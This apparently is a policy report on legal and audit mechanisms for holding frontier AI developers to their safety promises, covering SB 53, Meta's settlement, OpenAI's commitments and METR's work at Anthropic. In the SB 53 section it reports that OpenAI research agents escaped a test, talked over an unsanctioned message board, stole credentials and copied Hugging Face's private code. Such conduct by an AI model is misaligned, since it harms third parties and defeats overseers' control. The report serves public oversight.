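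In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements about its factories were commercial speech, because they were factual claims about its own operations, made to promote sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. A statement such as "We monitor our models during testing" closely resembles Nike's claims. Altman's predictions about superintelligence are much more like political speech, so a state would have difficulty penalising him for them. The nonprofits can still use such predictions as evidence of what the companies knew.

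Kasky did not have to show that he had lost anything, because he sued before the 2004 change. Today the state would be better suited to bring a case like his.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The closest completed case concerns children on social media. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive, and their original 2023 complaint also accused it of misleading the public about the dangers. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

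The reported maximum payment ranges from $17.1 billion (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*) to $18 billion (Holt, 2026, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*). Either figure is roughly a month of Meta's revenue, a far larger share of revenue than Boeing paid the SEC.

Meta also agreed to restrict late-night use and to set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, who cannot lift it on their own. The settlement needed a court's approval, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). These terms change the product itself, which most of the SEC's settlements did not do.

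Checking compliance will be difficult. Anyone can see whether Instagram has a two-hour limit, but a 15-year-old can avoid it by registering as an adult, and Meta holds the data on how many do. TechRadar's *Meta settles its alleged social media harm case for $18B* carried a headline warning that the changes "may be almost impossible to enforce". The settlement's main terms cover the money and the limits, but promised limits are much less useful without an outside monitor who can inspect Meta's data. It is too early to tell whether teenagers' use has changed. Measuring that would require usage figures from before and after the limits, including for teenagers who gave a false age.

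James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to damaging evidence emerging at the trial and to pending California legislation. The timing fits that explanation, since Meta settled within days of the trial's start. The AI suits have not yet put a company under similar pressure.

The settlement also addresses companies' fear of losing customers to less careful rivals. Meta has to pay in full only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue those companies too. OpenAI has likewise asked the states for rules that cover the whole AI industry. A similar condition could reduce the business a developer loses by accepting strict testing terms first, though the states would have much less power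 over a developer based abroad.

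## What changes when the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework?

Since 1 January 2026, Californian law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. To show a violation, the state only has to prove that a company departed from its framework. It doesn't have to prove that the company deceived anyone, or that an investor or customer relied on the framework and lost money. The SEC used a similar rule against Goldman Sachs, whose staff had completed ESG questionnaires late.

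The law is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Anthropic supported the bill and several industry groups opposed it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

### What SB 53 requires

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

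A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally.

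When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public does not see the summaries sent to the office, because late amendments to the bill made them confidential.

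SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely and reasonably believed it had run every promised test, and said so, could avoid a penalty for the statement but still face one for a missing test.

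SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the act but faces no penalty under it.

### Changing the promise

A developer can rewrite its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one, so the publication rule mainly prevents secret changes.

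The act also requires companies to review their frameworks every year, but to update them only "as appropriate". OpenAI had not updated its April 2025 Preparedness Framework by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose lawyers have criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring. That alone would not prove a violation, because OpenAI could have reviewed the framework and decided not to change it.

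### Protection for insiders

Outsiders can rarely see whether a company ran a test, so SB 53 protects some of the people who can. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

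If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a difficult standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The unnamed sources who told *Fortune* about OpenAI's compute pledge would not have qualified for it. Employees in other roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

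### A fine of up to $1 million

The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. For a company with about $500 million in annual revenue, barely enough to count as large, the maximum is 0.2% of revenue. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion, so the maximum would be 0.008% of its revenue, or what it earned in about 40 minutes. Alphabet, with revenue of just over $400 billion, earned $1 million in less than a minute and a half.

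The total could be higher because the act does not define what counts as one violation. If a company used an untested model for 30 days, a court might count one violation or 30. Even $30 million would be 0.2% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and delaying an important model by a month could cost the company far more.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and SB 53 doesn't give the state a specific power to block a release. Private plaintiffs who have lost money might be able to sue over a violation of the act under the Unfair Competition Law. They could seek an injunction, but not the $1 million penalty.

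### The law enforces what the company wrote

SB 53 specifies which subjects a developer's framework must cover, but not what the developer must promise about them. A company that promises to test every model before staff use it, and then misses one, has broken the law. If a second company promises to test models "where appropriate" and tests hardly any, the state would have much more trouble proving a violation, even though that company has been far less careful.

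The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that the act sets a low bar, requiring a company to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice and be honest about it. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

Ten months later, the complaint does not appear to have led to any enforcement action. In September, Not For Private Gain still described its allegation only as something some people had claimed. The Midas Project cannot seek the penalty itself, and the attorney general does not have to explain why he hasn't. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether his office accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, is still investigating, or never looked into the complaint.

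There is now also some doubt about which OpenAI document the act makes binding. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework provides for work with outside evaluators, whereas the new document says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new document is also largely about models released to others, though the Preparedness Framework covers models deployed inside the company as well.

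OpenAI could argue that only the newer document is enforceable. But SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, which also describes the older Preparedness Framework. Even if OpenAI's argument succeeded, falsely claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework could violate the law's ban on misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

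### Why the July attack fell outside the reporting rule

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the state said OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

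Under the definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and copied private code, which is serious but meets neither test.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining category applies. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and escaped from a test. That test was meant to measure their hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exception may not apply. However, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act sets out no way to measure that.

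The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident also fell outside the act's enforcement rules. This is less clear from the act's text, because the state can penalise a company for not following its framework even if there was no reportable incident. Whether the enforcement rules applied therefore depends on what OpenAI's framework required for research models. California's suit over the attack relies on consumer and nuisance law instead of the act.

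On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, as happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had not supported the bill until Newsom signed it.

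These amendments would require particular precautions regardless of what a company had promised. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said the cost of complying could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the precautions might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). As long as the act exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the smallest rivals would avoid most of the burden.

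The legislature was days from the end of its session, and the amendments do not appear to have passed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, which would have required safety testing of some models before release.

### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's SB 53. Developers must publish a framework, review it every year and justify material changes within 30 days. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The legislature first passed maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

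Connecticut's SB 5 deals mostly with other uses of AI, such as employment decisions. It requires quarterly summaries of internal risk reports, but this adds little for a company also covered by SB 53, which already requires large developers to share such reports with their leadership every quarter.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
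| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

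The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever is in their own frameworks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its signatories must write a framework, follow it, and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. They must also consider four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they have to justify the decision to the AI Office.

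OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, the maximum fine would be 3% of revenue, or $390 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers yet, but a fine within four months would have been unusually quick.

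It is also unclear whether the European rules would have covered the July attack. The code gives signatories five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, and a break-in at another company seems to qualify. But the act applies to models placed on the European market, and OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model it had never released.

### The promises OpenAI made in order to restructure

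State officials can also make promises binding by bargaining for them. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because California supervises charitable assets held in the state and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware.

OpenAI made its concessions to California in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security, the new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Delaware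 obtained similar commitments, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

OpenAI can revise a safety framework on its own, but it can terminate this agreement only with the California attorney general's written consent. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. But the agreement sets no fines, and OpenAI only has to give advance notice before materially changing the committee's authority. When the deal was announced, Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) noted that important questions about its safeguards remained unanswered.

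Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 of the commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three, and the other four as partly met, unclear or not yet due.

The best evidence that the agreement matters is the testimony of Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company did not push back. But the committee already had its powers before the restructuring, so the agreement may have had little to do with the delays.

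One of the three potential breaches concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain bases this claim on incidents such as the July attack. Such incidents are weak evidence, because directors with the right priorities can still fail to prevent an accident, or may never have heard about the problem. Minutes of their meetings would be better evidence. The critics have a stronger point about resources. The safety committee consists of part-time board members, and the critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company.

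Few regulators will get a similar opportunity. OpenAI had to negotiate because it began as a charity and wanted to change its structure, a position Google and Meta have never been in.

### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could cancel the duty to follow a framework without replacing it. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in July 2025. That month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed limiting federal funding for states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force must persuade judges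 that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

A federal law could also be stricter. The Next Web reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants mandatory national safety standards and expects an opportunity to pass them in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives. The law's wording on pre-emption would matter as much as its standards. A clause that overrode only AI-specific state laws would end SB 53 but might leave general consumer law intact, so California's suit against OpenAI could continue.

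### Does compulsory disclosure violate free speech?

xAI is already challenging another Californian transparency law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, is too vague, and forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. xAI has appealed, Pao and colleagues report. In April it also sued to block Colorado's AI Act, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*.

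Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that xAI's arguments could also be raised against other transparency laws. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make companies disclose plain facts about their products, so a requirement to list data sources is easier to defend than SB 53's requirement to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably compelled the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument about having to publish its opinion on whether its model poses a catastrophic risk.

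SB 53's other main rules would be easier to defend. The ban on misleading statements is mostly aimed at false commercial speech, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and the duty to follow a framework regulates conduct. The act is also severable, so if a court struck down the duty to publish, the duties to write a framework and comply with it could survive. But the public might then never see the framework, and only insiders and the state could notice a violation.

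## What does an audit attestation certify, and what could it certify about an AI company?

An audit would send someone independent into an AI company to check, for example, whether it ran the safety tests it promised. In the formal version, called an attestation, an independent practitioner signs an opinion on whether a company's claim meets stated criteria. The opinion covers only that claim, so its value depends heavily on what the company chose to claim.

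### Two models from accounting

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 concerns internal controls, which are procedures meant to make sure that people follow a stated rule, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Every year, a listed company's managers must report on whether its controls over financial reporting are effective, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give an opinion too. Both look for material weaknesses, which are flaws that leave a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed. If even one exists at the end of the year, the managers cannot call the controls effective.

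The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed SOC 2 for companies that handle other firms' data, such as cloud providers. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but many business customers insist on one. Anthropic and OpenAI have SOC 2 reports, but these cover the protection of customers' data, not the dangers of the models. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

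| | Section 404 | SOC 2 Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who demands it | Congress | Customers |
| Subject | Controls over financial reporting | Controls over security, plus up to four other subjects the company chooses |
| Time covered | The last day of the financial year | The whole period |
| What readers see | The opinion and any material weaknesses | Each control, how the auditor tested it, and each failure |
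| Who can read it | Anyone | Usually customers who agree to keep it confidential |
| Who checks the auditor | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), under the SEC | State licensing boards and other accountancy firms |

SOC 2 is the better model for the contents of an AI audit report, because readers can see every failure the auditor found. Section 404 is better as a model for requiring companies to be audited, but it covers only financial reporting, so it can't simply be extended to safety tests. The judge in the SolarWinds case refused to extend a related law on accounting controls even to cybersecurity.

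### An attestation step by step

Suppose an AI developer claims that it tested every model before internal use in 2027, and hires an auditor to attest to this.

The company's managers first put the claim in writing and sign it. They and the auditor then need criteria for deciding whether it is true. For example, does a slightly retrained version of an old model count as new? Does internal use begin when one researcher sends the model a prompt, or when the whole company gets access? Which tests does the company have to run?

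Several disputes over safety commitments have depended on what the commitment's terms mean. xAI, for instance, said its limit on how often a model could lie did not apply to a model designed for coding. Professional standards call for criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete, so an auditor would have wanted xAI to settle which models the limit covered before the work began. A company could still choose a convenient definition, but readers of the auditor's report would see it.

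The scope determines which parts of the company the auditor examines. If the claim covered only models the company sells, the auditor would not examine research models, including the kind that OpenAI mainly blamed for the attack on Hugging Face.

Evidence comes from test reports, computer logs and interviews. A log entry made automatically when an employee first opened a model is better evidence than a form filled in later. Data the auditor extracts is better than a screenshot from the company.

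The auditor first checks the control's design, often by following one model through the whole process. A design that keeps a model locked until the system has recorded its test results is better than one that relies on busy researchers to remember to request a test. But managers might still override the lock whenever a deadline is close. To find out whether the control operated all year, the auditor picks models from different months and compares the time of each test with the time of first use. A lock that the company installed in November could pass a design check in December, even though it was not in place for the first ten months of the year.

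The asset manager DWS would probably have failed both checks, because its research template did not require analysts to record ESG factors and many of their notes left them out.

If staff used a model before its test, the auditor records an exception, asks why it happened, and may check more models to see whether it was a one-off. An exception does not always change the auditor's opinion about controls, because a control can be effective without being perfect. But a single exception makes a claim about *every* model false, so the company would have to reword the claim or accept a worse opinion.

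Finally, the auditor signs an opinion. A clean opinion means the claim is right in all important respects, and a qualified opinion means it is right except for a specified problem. An adverse opinion means the claim is seriously wrong. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence to decide, they issue a disclaimer.

All of this describes reasonable assurance, the level that both Section 404 and SOC 2 require. In a limited assurance engagement, which is cheaper, the auditor mostly asks questions and looks for odd patterns, such as 40 new models but only 31 test reports. The auditor then concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a positive finding.

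### How many models would an auditor have to check?

Auditors usually check a sample, often about 25 cases for a control that operates every day. If the company broke its rule for 5% of a large number of models, an audit of 25 randomly chosen models would have about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding no violations. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor would need to check 59 models.

| Share of models that broke the rule | Chance that 25 random cases show no breach | Clean cases needed to bring that chance below 5% |
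|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A company can survive a few missing signatures on payments, but one untested model could do serious damage, so an AI auditor would want to catch breaches much rarer than 5%. That may be practical, because if staff used 40 new models in a year, the auditor could check them all. The auditor would have to sample only if there were thousands of models, as there might be if the company counted every version it saved during training.

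The list the auditor samples from can matter more than the size of the sample. If the auditor samples from the company's file of test reports, every model on the list has a test, so even 2,995 clean cases would never reveal an untested model. The auditor should start from the access logs, which show the models that staff used, and look for the matching tests. The calculation also assumes that nobody forged the records.

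### What a clean opinion would leave open

Even if the auditor checked every model and found no breach, the tests might have been poor. Unless the criteria demand serious elicitation, a ten-minute test could satisfy them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether companies' training has taught models to game the benchmarks. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran a benchmark and reported the score correctly without knowing whether the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

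The rule might also be too weak. The company in the example promised to test its models before using them, but not to act on the results. It could discover that a model was good at breaking out of test environments, give the model to all its engineers anyway, and still receive a clean audit opinion.

An auditor could attest to a stronger claim if the company made one, for example, that it never gave staff a model that scored above a stated limit on a named test. "Our models are safe" would be much harder to attest to because there are no agreed criteria for it. But if a company gave its opinion that a risk was low, an auditor could check the facts behind that opinion and look for omitted test results, much as an investor would want to do under the *Omnicare* rule.

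### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft had signed the 2023 pledges but did not sign the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

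This resembles the arrangement for financial reporting, except that it creates no legal requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They also committed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have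 no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies therefore must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. Early hiring could be useful if the auditors spot vague standards in time to fix them. But auditors who help write the standards will later judge a company against their own work.

The accord's controls also overlap only partly with the companies' published commitments. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways. A company could have good controls for all of these and still publish a risk report late, or release a model without a safeguard that its framework calls for. An audit could find such gaps only if the company asked its auditor to check compliance with the framework too.

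### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a six-member team from METR "employee-like access". The team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company compared this to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

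According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

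Anthropic had broader powers over METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work began in August, before the announcement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

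Anthropic could redact anything not already public, which allowed it to remove most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check it.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) repeated the company's admission that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial secrecy justifies withholding the material from the public but not from a parliamentary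 committee.

Financial auditing supports Byrne's argument. Auditors keep their clients' secrets too, but PCAOB inspectors can read an auditor's working papers in confidence and judge whether the evidence supported the opinion. Nobody has a comparable right to inspect METR's work at Anthropic.

METR's reviews also differ from attestations in a more basic way: METR examines the company's reasoning, makes its own estimate and says how uncertain that estimate is, whereas an attestation compares a signed claim with agreed criteria and gives one of a few standard opinions. This is how METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated AI's effect on the company's research. An auditor whose only task was to check that the report came out on time would have missed this. The drawback of METR's approach is that another evaluator could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

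METR partly relies on what companies tell it, as financial auditors do. To review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR (2025) read unredacted internal documents and asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers. Financial auditors also collect written assurances from managers, but professional standards forbid them from substituting these for other evidence.

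### Levels of assurance for AI

A two-week review of documents and a year spent inside a company could both be called an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell them apart. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits.

The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Reasonable and limited assurance differ mainly in how much evidence the auditor gathers. The proposed levels also differ in how much access the auditor has and how far the conclusion depends on the company's honesty. Rival companies that agreed to slow down together would probably want one of the higher levels, because each would have a strong motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge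 that the methods for those levels still need development.

Some auditors are trying to combine accounting with technical tests on a smaller scale. The AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, have announced a joint service that pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly tests of the agents. The service is for businesses that sell or use agents, and it would not establish whether a developer had followed its safety framework.

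### Who is qualified to audit an AI company?

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. By contrast, only a licensed accountancy firm can sign a SOC 2 report, and only a firm registered with the PCAOB can audit a listed company.

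Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, has also asked for rules, and the summary of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) mentions protecting careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms could gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, so the particular rules they want deserve a close look, but they are right about the gap in the accord.

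Licensing could also exclude the people who understand the models best, such as METR's staff, because METR is not an accountancy firm. Desai accepts that assurance professionals and technical evaluators each have expertise the other lacks. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

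Cotra, giving her own views and not METR's, has a more fundamental objection. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She wants them to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to auditing procedures, because checking whether a test took place before staff first used a model requires no new science.

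### Payment, independence and penalties

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who depends on the fee has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is meant to limit this conflict of interest. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, the auditor's lead partner must change every five years, and the auditor cannot also sell the client certain other services, such as designing its financial systems.

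METR avoids the problem of fees because it is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts a significant amount of free model use. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still not independent. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if accountants' conflict-of-interest rules applied to it.

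METR disclosed those ties itself and has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, which counts against the idea that friendship has silenced it. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. Throwing METR out would be embarrassing, but Anthropic could do it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

Anthropic has also appointed Accenture, a consultancy, as an evaluator. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, and Accenture is large enough that it may well meet this. But Accenture would probably fail the SEC's standard for auditors, which generally bars an accountancy firm from auditing a company with which it has a direct business relationship.

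The accord has no penalty for a company that hires a weak auditor or ignores a critical one. Mascellino reports that the accord's text allows for the measures to become law eventually, but the signatories have only promised to carry them out voluntarily.

An attestation could still make existing laws easier to use. If managers sign a claim that they tested every model in 2027, and it is false, regulators and investors have a specific statement to challenge. If the auditor had told those managers about exceptions, they would struggle to argue that they did not know the claim was false. But a clean opinion could help the company in a lawsuit over the claim, because managers who relied on a competent audit can more easily show that they believed what they said.

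## When do auditors report what they find?

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors at some industrial plants but not at others, to measure how much auditors' dependence on their clients distorts audits. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the pollution limits, and the plants polluted less.

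### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

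Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions for the new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

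Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The difference was clearest for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
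| Repeat particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

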